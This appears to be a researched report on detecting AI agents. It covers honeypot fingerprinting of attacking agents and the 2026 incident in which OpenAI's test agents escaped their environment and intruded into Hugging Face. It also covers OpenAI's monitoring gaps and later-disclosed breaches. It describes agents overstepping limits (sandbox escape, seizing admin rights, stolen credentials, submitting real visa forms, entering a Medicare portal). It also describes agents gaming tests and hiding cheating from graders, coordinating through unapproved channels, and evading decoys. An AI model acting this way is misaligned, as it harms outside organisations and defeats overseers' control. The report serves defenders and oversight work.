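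The fleet controller identified the correct harness in 92% of runs, compared with 25% for guessing among the four. In 44% of runs, strict evidence pointed to a single harness, which was always the correct one. Most of the other correct answers relied on weaker clues that the model could have produced itself, for example by setting its own time limit. Of the six errors, three came from these weaker clues and three from sessions too short to provide useful evidence. Claude Opus 5 was the only model run in Claude Code, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of that model from those of that harness.

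Every visitor in these experiments was an agent, so the results don't show how often the traps would mistake a person for one. An ordinary script would be unlikely to write three acceptable documents about a substation, but a person could.

### Agents told to hide their model

Pasquini and colleagues then instructed six models to conceal their identity and give a particular false name when asked. The agents attacked the A2A desk to try to get in. They gave the false name in 92% of runs, and the accuracy of declared names fell from 95% to 8%. Combined accuracy fell just as far, because the method gives any valid name priority over the writing.

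Using the writing alone, the classifier still identified the right model in 77% of these runs, compared with 81% without the instruction. Both figures are higher than in the main experiment, partly because the classifier had already seen these models attack the same trap with the same goal.

Pasquini and colleagues propose accepting a declared name only if the defender has a fingerprint for that model, and otherwise identifying the model from its writing. This rule raised combined accuracy under concealment from 8% to 79%. But all three false names in the experiment belonged to models without fingerprints, so the result doesn't show how well the rule handles false names that belong to fingerprinted models. The experiment didn't cover other ways of hiding a model. Defenders could also compare the declared name with the writing and treat a mismatch as a sign of concealment.

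### Comparison with Trace

An earlier method called Trace, by Ediga and Chattopadhyay, identifies an attacking agent's model family from the shell commands it runs on a honeypot. Pasquini and colleagues report that Trace was right in 98% of sessions, compared with 90 to 92% in their own study. The figures are not directly comparable, because Trace chose among only seven models, each from a different family, while the 15 models in the newer study included close relatives such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

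Trace's test also used a single scenario, with the same kinds of sessions in training and testing, and did not include identifying the harness. But Trace doesn't require the agent to give a name or write prose. The two methods could work together, since the shibboleth SSH trap already records shell commands, though Pasquini and colleagues have not yet used those commands for identification.

Unless an agent gives its name, both methods can recognise only models for which they have examples. The writing classifier always picks the closest known model, even if the real one is missing from its collection. An outside defender would probably have no examples of an AI company's unreleased model, so if such a model escaped and concealed its name, the classifier would misidentify it. Someone who captured a few of its attacks could still add the model to the collection and recognise later attacks.

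### When agents recognise the decoy

If an agent realises that a server is a decoy, it may leave or change its behaviour. Pasquini and colleagues cite an attack agent called Rouxii that correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt included specific clues, compared with 19% without them. In another study they cite, agents could skip machines they suspected of being honeypots.

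Attackers sometimes interact with decoys even when they suspect a network contains them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study in which all 120 professional testers interacted with decoys on a network, even when the researchers had warned them that decoys existed. But each person has to learn to spot decoys individually, whereas a detection technique added to a popular agent harness becomes available to all its users at once.

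Planted instructions are especially easy for agents to notice. Pasquini and colleagues tested five models to compare planted instructions with a declarative gate on the MCP server. The gate obtained the agent's true model name in 14 of 15 runs, while the planted instruction obtained it in none of 30. Every agent that met the planted text recognised it as a prompt injection, and in 12 of the 21 runs counted, the agent then called the server a honeypot or trap. No agent treated the gate as hostile during an attack, although two of nine mentioned it in later interviews.

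Agents still responded to the planted instruction, which was to send their model's name to a particular address. They sent 27 messages there with false or missing names. Those messages would be enough to reveal an agent's presence, which was all that Reworr and Volkov's first test required.

The researchers had to exclude 20 runs from the comparison of agents' suspicions because the agents had looked up the server's internal name, which contained the word "trap". Defenders can look for such mistakes by testing a decoy with their own agents before deploying it. *Honeyval* (2026) provides a framework for testing decoy web services this way. Its attackers include the coding agents Claude Code and Gemini CLI, which can normally report that they have detected a honeypot and leave.

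### What a count of agents can show

Palisade found 14 potential agents in more than 21 million attempts, which may suggest that attacking agents are extremely rare. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, a post about the project's first three months, similarly concluded that mass hacking with agents was in the very early stages of adoption, because agents accounted for well below 2.5% of recorded attacks.

But the ratio doesn't measure what share of attackers use agents, because it counts attempts, and one attacker can make many. The busiest address on the December 2025 dashboard made 156,368 attempts, while the 14 potential agents came from only seven addresses. A script that guesses passwords all day adds far more to the total than an agent that gets in once and looks around.

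The count also leaves out agents that ignored the planted instructions. If the test caught only 10% of agents, there would have been about 140, or roughly seven per million attempts. For agents to have made even 1% of the attempts, the test would have had to miss all but 14 of about 210,000 agent attempts. Agents therefore almost certainly made a tiny share of the attempts on this decoy.

The number of potential agents stayed at 14 while the honeypot recorded more than four million further attempts. Either no more agents came, or newer ones ignored the honeypot's instructions. To find out which, the operators would need to test the honeypot regularly with current agents and measure the share it detects.

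A decoy also attracts only some kinds of attacker. An agent targeting a particular bank has no reason to try a random SSH server, and an employee's coding agent normally has no reason to probe strangers' systems. A self-exfiltrated model that rented its computers with stolen money might never touch a decoy. A honeypot count is therefore a minimum number of agents for one kind of attack, and a low count is weak evidence about how many agents are doing other things.

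Recent decoys have recorded more varied activity. Amazon's network caught its agent on an MCP server, and a small live deployment of shibboleth traps identified DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek Harness. Pasquini and colleagues had tested neither the model nor the harness, and they describe such findings as sparse so far. Faisal reports that Amazon's security chief also announced an 800% rise in attacks on AI software in 2026, but that figure does not measure attacks by agents.

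### Proposals for agent honeypots

Mittelsteadt and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommend building honeypots specifically for agents. They want governments and philanthropists to fund public research into which designs and tests work, because individual companies have little commercial reason to fund it. They also ask organisations that already run honeypots to start recording which visitors appear to be agents, even if the first estimates are rough. Finally, they recommend that governments become early customers for agent honeypots, since most potential buyers don't yet see agents as an immediate threat.

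The second recommendation seems the easiest to carry out. Amazon alone already runs tens of thousands of decoy sensors, and adding a test for agents to them should cost much less than building a new network. Honeypots cost from a few thousand dollars to millions, depending on how realistic and widespread they are.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest finding rogue agents by placing decoys near the things an agent would need to keep itself running, such as AI chips, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. An AI company could also create files that look like model weights and raise an alarm whenever they are read, changed or moved. This could expose an attempted self-exfiltration while the model was still on the company's computers. The decoy would work only if the model found the fake files and mistook them for real ones.

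An alarm from such a decoy would not show who was behind the agent. Mittelsteadt and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to distinguish an agent that has escaped human control from a highly autonomous one working for a person. Shibboleth traps don't solve it, because a criminal's agent and a rogue agent could use the same model and harness.

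## How Hugging Face detected an intruding agent

In July 2026, Hugging Face found an intruder in its production systems, the computers that run its public service. Within days it worked out that the intruder was an AI agent, but it couldn't tell whose. OpenAI identified the agent as its own. Its models had been taking a test of hacking ability and had gone looking for the solutions. Hugging Face's software detected the intrusion by combining many weak signals, but the alert didn't reach the people who could act on it in time to stop the agent from taking control of important systems.

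### Five days in July

OpenAI based its test on ExploitGym, an academic benchmark in which agents must write working attacks on 898 real software vulnerabilities. Some agents inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions. They escaped from OpenAI's test environment and took over a code-testing server that a third party had left open. From there they uploaded datasets designed to misuse the servers that automatically process Hugging Face users' uploads.

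Hugging Face described the intruder as a single agent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that there were many agents, and that they coordinated through a message board OpenAI had not approved.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline published on 27 July, covers about 17,600 recovered actions in about 6,280 clusters. The IT firm behind noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks them down by day:

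| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's test environment and setting up a base |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Taking control of servers in Hugging Face's production systems |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and using stolen credentials |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

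The agents entered production on Saturday and took their last recorded action at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after the security team had cut their network access. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, which TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* incorrectly gives as the date of containment. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that its models were probably responsible, and told the public the next day.

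The agents therefore spent about two and a half days inside, less than the nine or so days that victims in Mandiant's survey typically took when they discovered an intrusion themselves.

### From weak signals to one alert

In Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company explains that it found the intrusion with the help of a language model. The process had five stages:

1. Sensors and servers recorded telemetry.
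2. Anomaly detection picked out events that differed from normal activity.
3. A language model triaged these events, separating likely signs of an attack from the daily noise.
4. The system linked related signals from different places, and this combination exposed the intrusion.
5. The system rated how serious the alert was. A high enough rating should have paged an engineer on call.

The fourth stage mattered because few of the signals were alarming on their own. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem, writes on the website of the training company SANS that each of the agents' early probes fell below the threshold for involving a person.

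A simple calculation shows how much combining such signals can help. Suppose that one machine in 1,000 is compromised, and that each of several warning signs appears on 60% of compromised machines and 5% of clean ones. Each sign then multiplies the odds of a compromise by 0.6/0.05, or 12. If a sign appears on a share *r* of compromised machines and a share *f* of clean ones, and the signs are independent, then

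odds after *n* signs = original odds × (*r*/*f*)ⁿ.

One sign raises the probability of a compromise from 0.1% to only 1.2%. Two signs raise it to 13%, and three to 63%. An analyst would be right to ignore any one of these signs alone, but should investigate a machine that shows all three.

The signs of an intrusion are rarely independent. A faulty software update can make an uncompromised machine start unfamiliar programs, fail to log in to other services and contact new addresses, all within a minute. A language model may recognise the update as the common cause, which a fixed formula can't do. Hugging Face's success shows that this kind of triage can work, but we can't tell from one detected intrusion how many false alarms the system raises or how many intrusions it misses.

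The number of failed attempts probably also made the intrusion easier to notice. A failed attempt can leave evidence, such as a refused login or a request for something the server isn't allowed to read. Hugging Face emphasises that thousands of failures hid the few actions that worked, which makes it harder to reconstruct what the agents did.

### The alert that paged nobody

Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* reports that the security system combined the signals into a coherent picture of an attack but did not raise the alert's severity or page the on-call engineers. TechTrenches gives the same account. Noze, working from the same timeline, reports instead that the signals were never correlated during the attack. Hugging Face's first disclosure supports Hatagale, because the company wrote that correlating the signals flagged the compromise.

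The difference affects what a company should fix. If the system never connected the signals, it needs better analysis. If it connected them but rated the result too low, it needs better rules for deciding when to interrupt someone.

The timing made this worse, since the agents did most of their work inside Hugging Face over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This change would have helped in July only if the system had also rated the alert as severe. Rating more alerts as severe would also mean that more false alarms wake people up.

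The delay probably mattered a lot. Hatagale calculates that the agents took about thirteen hours to get from running code on one server to administrator control of several clusters, which are groups of servers managed together. According to Noze, the decisive step came at 22:43 UTC on Saturday, when the agents used a stolen credential that Hugging Face had mistakenly given administrator rights on several clusters. They stayed active for another 39 hours. An engineer paged soon after the first code ran would have had most of Saturday to stop them, though it isn't clear how early the system had enough evidence to justify a page.

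By the time Hugging Face responded, the agents had read five datasets of benchmark solutions and obtained several of the company's credentials. OpenAI later reported that the agents had run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. A CyberScoop commentary concludes that detection limited the damage but did not stop the attack. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, datasets or software.

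Most of what outsiders know about the detection comes from Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to the timeline, so the timeline isn't a fully independent account of the attack. OpenAI's later report gives the same dates for the production compromise as Hugging Face, and the security firm CrowdStrike checked key findings in that report. OpenAI couldn't confirm how Hugging Face's triage worked, because it wasn't watching Hugging Face's alerts.

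### Rebuilding the attack from the agents' own logs

Much of the evidence for the timeline came from outside Hugging Face. While stopping the intrusion, responders retrieved logs that the agents had left on the third-party server they used as a base. The responders matched these logs to commands and to records from Hugging Face's own servers.

The 17,600 figure therefore counts only the actions that responders could recover, not those that Hugging Face's sensors detected. More than a quarter of the actions date from 9 and 10 July, before the agents had entered production. If the agents had deleted their logs from the outside server, Hugging Face would have had to rely on its own records and would probably have reconstructed much less.

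Reading so many actions by hand was impractical, so Hugging Face gave the log to analysis agents driven by language models. These agents reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the intruders had touched, and separated real damage from activity that had no effect. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days.

The intruders had compressed and encrypted some of the material, but they left the encryption key in their logs. Noze reports that an ordinary text search found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that Hugging Face recovered once it had the key. A company that relied on the text search alone would not have known to replace the other stolen credentials.

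The logs also contained false evidence. According to Lee, the agents' musings and pieces of benchmark code were mixed in with the record of the attack, and responders couldn't tell some of the code from real rootkits, programs that give an intruder hidden control of a machine. As a result, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Its first disclosure had described some of the activity as a decoy, which suggests a deliberate attempt to mislead. But Lee thinks the agents produced the false evidence unintentionally, which fits their carelessness with the key.

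False evidence of this kind can also mislead automated analysis, because a language model might mistake an invented event for a real one. Hugging Face can check the agents' logs against its own records, but only for actions that reached its systems.

### Why hosted models refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading models that run on their providers' servers. Noze and Hatagale identify the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The responders had to submit many real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked these requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

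The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. GLM-5.2 worked out how the intruders had encoded their data and decoded most of it. Running the model locally also kept the attack data, including live credentials, inside the company.

Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety filters on hosted models. Such filters had not restricted the intruding agents, because OpenAI had switched off its usual protections to measure what the models could do. Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose a capable model they can run themselves and test it before they need it. Lee gives the same advice and argues that arranging an exception with a provider is no substitute. The advice seems right for the first hours of an incident, when waiting for approval can be harmful, although a small company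 may not have the hardware to run a large model.

Refusals could do more harm during triage than during an investigation. The responders in July knew that the hosted models had declined and could look for another model. If a triage model declined to read an alert and the system treated the refusal as a low rating, nobody would know that the alert had gone unread. Companies that use hosted models for triage can test for this by giving the models records of real attacks.

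### Signs that the intruder was an agent

By 16 July, Hugging Face had concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole intrusion. iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* and Elastic, which sells security-monitoring software, list the behaviour that persuaded the responders. Most of this behaviour reflects how these particular agents worked, so a more careful agent might not show it.

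| Sign | Likely cause | Would a more careful agent show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating actions that had already succeeded, sometimes within seconds | Parallel agents unaware of each other's results | Sometimes |
| Skilled moves followed by malformed or pointless commands | Lost context and model errors | Less often |
| Routes that no human intruder would choose | An unusual goal, such as passing a test | Only with a similar goal |
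| Names of benchmark tasks in searches | Instructions from the test | Not outside a test |
| Thousands of lines of incoherent text | Hallucination by the model | Less often |
| Encryption keys left in logs | Little effort to protect secrets | Probably not |
| Many different approaches tried in parallel | Cheap trial and error | Probably, unless it needed fewer attempts |

OpenAI's report supports the explanation for the repeated actions. After one agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server return private files, agents in separate test runs reproduced the technique, even though they had a message board for sharing results. Better coordination would reduce such repetition, but any operation that starts many agents afresh is likely to produce some.

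The benchmark names were probably the most informative clue, because they suggested what the agents were trying to do. They are also the clue least likely to recur, because a criminal's agent would not be trying to pass a test. Its searches might still reveal a different goal, such as finding customer payment data.

Trying many approaches seems the hardest habit for an intruding agent to give up. Hugging Face found that most of the agent's actions achieved nothing, but that together they explored enough options to find a route through several systems. Hatagale counts only 56 actions that copied data out, about 0.3% of the total. An agent that made far fewer attempts would set off fewer alarms but would also be less likely to find a way in by trial and error. This trade-off will help defenders less as models improve, because a more capable agent may find a route with fewer mistakes.

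Pace is a weaker clue than the totals suggest. Even on the busiest day, the agents averaged about five actions a minute. A person couldn't keep that up for 24 hours, but ordinary automation on a cluster runs much faster. Hatagale recommends alerts for activity too fast for a person to sustain. These would be useful for accounts that only people use but would raise constant false alarms on servers.

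All these signs distinguish an agent from a person, but they don't show whether the agent is an intruder, because a company's own coding agent also repeats commands and makes syntax errors. Elastic therefore advises using the signs as context for other alerts, not as grounds for blocking a program.

Hugging Face could not tell from the signs who was responsible. It suspected that the agents used either a hosted model with bypassed safeguards or an unrestricted model with published weights. In fact, OpenAI was testing its own models, and the one that carried out most of the attack was unreleased, so a honeypot classifier would have had no earlier sample of its writing. According to the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack.

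### Rules based on outcomes

Many security systems rely on detection rules, which search telemetry for a specified pattern and raise an alert when they find it. Some rules depend on which tool is running, and may flag a known hacking program or ignore everything an approved coding agent does. Others depend on the outcome, and may flag any program that reads stored passwords.

Elastic compared the public accounts of the intrusion with its own rules and recommends concentrating on four outcomes:

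- A server program that processes data or web requests starts a shell, a download tool or a decoder.
- A program collects credentials from settings, files or cloud accounts.
- Someone uses those credentials in an unusual way, for example to list a cluster's secrets from a new address.
- A recently created program, or one connected with AI, contacts an unusual destination, often after encoding data.

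These rules should stay useful longer than rules about tools because an intruder can easily change tools but usually still needs credentials to reach more systems. At Hugging Face, the agents mostly used ordinary administrative commands and valid stolen credentials, so a list of malicious programs would have matched little of their activity. A rule that treated all of the dataset processor's activity as safe would have done even worse, since the first malicious code ran inside it.

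Elastic recommends keeping the outcome rules on for approved agents too. An approval list misses a hijacked agent, but the rules would help because collecting cloud passwords triggers a match whichever program does it.

The intrusion also shows gaps in the four outcomes. The agents first got data out of a production server by making its normal software return private files, without starting another program. An alert for new shells would not have fired at that point. An alert for unusual credential use could have detected the agents later, once they began using the credentials they had read.

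Unusual destinations were also difficult to use as a clue, because the agents passed commands and results through ordinary public websites, including Hugging Face's own datasets. Noze points out that such sites have excellent reputations, so a blocklist of bad domains would not include them. A better rule would check whether a particular server normally contacts a site. Even that would probably miss data hidden in Hugging Face datasets, because the server normally handles datasets.

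These rules raise more false alarms on some machines than on others. A server that only converts datasets has little reason to start a shell or list a cluster's secrets, so either event deserves attention there, but a coding agent on a developer's laptop may do both during normal work. Elastic suggests adjusting the noisier rules to each machine's role.

Elastic's post names about 50 rules. If each wrongly flagged one machine in 1,000 per day, a company with 1,000 machines would receive about 50 false alarms a day. Outcome rules therefore still need something like Hugging Face's triage to combine their alerts. Elastic also sells such a tool, a language model that groups alerts into a suspected chain of attack.

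Elastic has an interest in concluding that its products cover the attack, and it chose the relevant rules after Hugging Face had published what happened. Its triage demonstration used public information and mock data, so it can't show how the system would perform among Hugging Face's real alerts. Elastic doesn't claim complete coverage and excludes custom harnesses built to avoid its rules. The argument for detecting outcomes rather than tools is convincing without the demonstration, but nobody has yet used this intrusion to measure how much better outcome rules perform.

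Hugging Face has made such a measurement easier by publishing a replay of the intrusion on its website, with the 17,613 actions divided into nine phases. Hatagale suggests running a realistic copy of the attack against a company's defences and recording which action first triggers each rule. A rule that fires at action 5,000 gives responders much more time than one that fires at action 15,000, even though both detect the intrusion.

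The company would also need to run the same rules on its normal activity to count false alarms. Hugging Face has removed or disguised the real hostnames and credentials in the replay, so the replay is better for testing rules about behaviour than rules that look for particular addresses.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, checked that the accounts could write to the platform, and shared the credentials with other agents. A fake credential in the same dataset could have alerted Hugging Face earlier, the day before the agents entered production. Lee recommends planting such credentials widely because agents can't easily tell them from real ones. Some agents have recognised honeypots in experiments, so this isn't always true, but the agents in this intrusion were willing to try whatever they found.

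### What a loud agent can show

The intruding agents at Hugging Face made thousands of failed attempts and left their logs and an encryption key behind. But they also encoded their data, switched to another channel when one was blocked and, according to noze, did cleanup on the last day. All three measures made monitoring harder, but the first two also helped the agents move data past technical obstacles, so those two aren't good evidence of a plan to stay hidden. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to cheat on a test, in which case they would have needed to avoid discovery only until they had the answers.

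The case is therefore better evidence about careless agents than about how well agents can hide. It shows that a well-equipped victim can find a noisy group of agents within days, without help from the agents' developer and before the developer has noticed. Detection was also easier because Hugging Face already had a language model reading its alerts, and because the agents broke into narrow-purpose servers, where strange behaviour stands out. Even so, the agents gained administrator control on the first day. Detection within days may be too late to stop an agent that needs only a few hours to reach its goal.

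OpenAI's agents had also used Hugging Face less conspicuously before the July attack. According to OpenAI's report, on 13 May an agent in a training run used a Hugging Face user's exposed access token to look for a file. On 26 May, other agents used exposed tokens to create a repository, and one set up a small program on the site to relay web traffic. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack.

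These agents had no more permission than the ones that broke in later, but they used valid tokens to do things that Hugging Face's customers do every day. Outcome rules would have had little to flag, except perhaps a token being used from a new address. OpenAI uncovered the activity in its own investigation and disclosed it more than two months after it happened.

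## How OpenAI's monitoring handled its own agents

Hugging Face discovered the July intruders without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI had more information because it could read the agents' commands, messages and reasoning. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI describes four occasions between late May and 19 July when its staff or tools detected a problem. Three came before the break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI admits that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

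### Notes between agents in May

The agents worked in containers with limited or no internet access. They installed software through Artifactory, a program on OpenAI's network that stores copies of software packages and downloads new ones. Many runs shared one Artifactory login, so an agent in one run could leave a file where an agent in another would find it.

On 12 May an agent in a training run couldn't get a protein database file it needed, and left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. Starting the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board. OpenAI doesn't mention anyone noticing this during the first two weeks. The agents could post notes with the login OpenAI had supplied, so a tool that watches for break-ins had little to flag.

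By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw that let them use Artifactory to fetch pages from the internet. Around that date, an internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI does not name the team or describe any action it took. Agents kept using both the board and the flaw in June.

### The test that was allowed to continue

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym, the hacking test, gained administrator rights over Artifactory and created two administrator accounts. The next day a security tool raised an alert for a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to see which services answer. Responders correctly concluded that the sweep came from an ExploitGym run and that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop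 the run.

The agents kept their administrator rights for another eight days and installed plugins that let them run commands on the Artifactory server. Late on 4 July their heavy use made the server unavailable. After an alert on 5 July, responders investigated and found the unauthorized account and the plugins. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. On 5 and 6 July they also removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the vulnerable functions. OpenAI reported the vulnerability to JFrog, which makes Artifactory, on 6 July.

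OpenAI therefore discovered the takeover because the agents had overloaded the server. A quieter group might have kept its access for much longer.

The repairs held for about two days. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC on 8 July an agent reached a public website through the rebuilt Artifactory. Later that day, agents set up a new message board by writing messages in folder names. OpenAI had trained the model behind these agents while the old board existed, and it found that training had rewarded using improvised channels. The failure to act in May probably made the July agents quicker to look for such a channel.

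### From the July alert to Hugging Face

OpenAI does not mention any alert from the days when its agents were inside Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual requests made under Artifactory's roles to the system that manages access rights. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, agents took full control of the machine running Artifactory and gained administrator rights over a cluster. They also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. OpenAI describes no attempt to disable the sensors, but those credentials might have let an agent interfere with them.

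Responders discovered the link to Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the agents first entered its production systems. They found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an account at an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials, and its investigators had come across the same account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

During the clean-up, responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. New administrator accounts should be rare on a package server, so an alert for each one would probably have caused few false alarms.

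### Why recognition took so long

Tests of hacking ability such as ExploitGym are among the hardest places to use ordinary security alerts, because the agents are supposed to look for weaknesses. Suppose that 90% of the runs that break out of the test environment perform a port sweep, and so do 60% of the runs that stay inside. A sweep then multiplies the odds of a break-out by only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If 90% of compromised office laptops performed a sweep but only 0.1% of uncompromised ones did, the same alert would multiply the odds of a compromise by 900.

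Notes left for agents in other runs are much better evidence, because no ExploitGym task calls for them. The responders on 27 June also had that evidence, so the resemblance to normal test activity can't fully explain their decision. OpenAI gives no reason for the decision. The responders may have believed that the agents were still contained, because all the activity they had traced was on OpenAI's own network.

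One team had seen the message board in May, and the on-call responders identified it on 27 June. But OpenAI writes that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. They were repairing a compromised server without knowing that separate runs were cooperating. OpenAI says its procedures caused some of the difficulty, because a misbehaving model did not fit neatly under either safety or security and required experts from several teams.

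Checking agents' reasoning was the kind of monitoring most likely to connect these events. OpenAI already used automated monitors to do this for the coding agents its staff used, but mostly not for agents in training and testing. Those agents' reasoning would have been revealing, because when the models tried to hide their cheating from automated graders by erasing or altering records, they wrote about it openly. None of the attempts that OpenAI observed changed the logs its monitors read. This kind of monitoring depends on models continuing to reason so openly.

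Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* is blunter than OpenAI about the result, and says the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Both criticisms are accurate, since nobody is known to have noticed the first notes in May, and on 27 June the right people understood much of what was happening but let it continue.

### Would the product safeguards have caught it?

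OpenAI claims that the safeguards on its commercial products, which were absent from the test, would have detected the incident. Its evidence covers three safeguards and supports the claim to a different degree for each.

OpenAI's products use classifiers to detect and block dangerous hacking. OpenAI reports that these classifiers would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym responses as unsafe. But the test required hacking, so they would presumably also have flagged agents that took the test honestly. They would have stopped the test without identifying which runs had escaped.

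The evidence for auto-review is more relevant because OpenAI tested it on a set of runs involved in the incident. Auto-review is a feature of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which a second model checks any action that needs extra permission before the agent can carry it out. OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. However, OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and does not report how many runs it used or how often auto-review flagged harmless actions.

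OpenAI also repeated ExploitGym with the harness and standing instructions from its products, and found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the test could fall more than a hundredfold. With that setup, fewer agents would have tried to break out, but the result doesn't show whether OpenAI would have noticed those that did.

OpenAI expanded its reasoning monitors after the incident. It writes that if the expanded monitors had been running in July, they would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible given how openly the models reasoned. But OpenAI improved its searches for this behaviour after learning what had happened, so success on the same incident is weak evidence of how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar one. An earlier page would also have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the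 run.

### What OpenAI changed

The changes to monitoring cover both what OpenAI records and how quickly staff have to act:

- Automated monitors now check the reasoning and actions of agents during reinforcement learning and testing of its leading models, as well as internal coding. OpenAI's goal is to cover every use in which a model has tools.
- The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour.
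- If the people paged can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
- All research systems will produce the same basic telemetry on access rights, network traffic and changes to infrastructure. OpenAI is also adding sensors on individual machines.
- Decoys will act as tripwires, and automated tests will check whether the controls still work.
- New tools will let responders halt every run of a given test or type of agent at once.

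Under the 30-minute rule, a run now has to stop unless someone can clear it. The rule might not have changed the decision of 27 June, because the responders did not doubt that the alert was real and judged the activity acceptable. OpenAI's planned escalation rules fit that case better, because they will list unauthorized coordination between agents as behaviour that requires a response.

The rule also means that a false alarm interrupts a training run or test if staff can't resolve it in half an hour. These interruptions will put pressure on OpenAI to make its monitors less sensitive. OpenAI has not published the monitors' false-positive rate.

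METR reported in October 2026 that it had found gaps in the system OpenAI was using in late July to monitor its internal agents.

### Breaches found in old records

The July break-in led AI companies to search their records for other cases. By mid-October, according to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 incidents of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June. Anthropic found that its models had entered the real systems of three outside companies. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two further cases that Anthropic disclosed in October.

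| Case | When it happened | Who found it | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, reviewing earlier training and test activity | About two months |
| Anthropic models enter three companies' systems | April for the earliest | Anthropic, reviewing old test runs | About three months or more for the earliest |
| Anthropic model files 20 US visa applications | May and August | Anthropic | At most about five months for the earliest |
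| Anthropic model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | July | Anthropic | About two months |

In the visa case, the model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. The department processed none of the applications, all of which were incomplete.

In these last two cases, the best evidence was in the developer's transcripts. The receiving organisations had little chance of recognising that an agent was responsible, because people also submit incomplete forms and send false tips to the police. One tip or a handful of forms also doesn't produce the thousands of failures that helped expose the agents at Hugging Face.

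Searching old transcripts is also easier than live monitoring, though it comes too late to prevent anything. Anthropic's three incidents in 141,006 runs amount to about one in 47,000. A search with a false-positive rate of one in a thousand would return about 141 harmless runs along with the real cases, and a small team could read them all in a few days. The same alerts would be much harder to handle if they arrived at night, each with a 30-minute limit.

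It also depends on whether the developer kept its records. If a company kept transcripts for only 90 days, as many do with security logs, evidence from April could have been gone by late July.

CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that many researchers at the leading AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. The published searches can't rule this out. They give only a minimum count, because a search finds only the kinds of behaviour that someone thought to look for.

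### The Medicare portal

The Australian case has the best-documented delays. An OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). Without an account or password, it found a way to make a Medicare statistics server run instructions sent through its public reporting page. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the agent did not reach anyone's medical records.

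Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on the Guardian, TechCrunch and OpenAI, gives the sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the activity while reviewing old records |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | Someone at the agency reads the email |
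| 15 September | The agency informs the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security |
| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details |

OpenAI took 84 days to notify the government. For about two-thirds of that time, OpenAI itself didn't know, but it then chose to wait nearly four more weeks. It said it had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give a detailed account, and conceded that it should have shared its early findings. Until the agency heard about the flaw, it had no reason to fix it, and anyone else who found the flaw could have used it.

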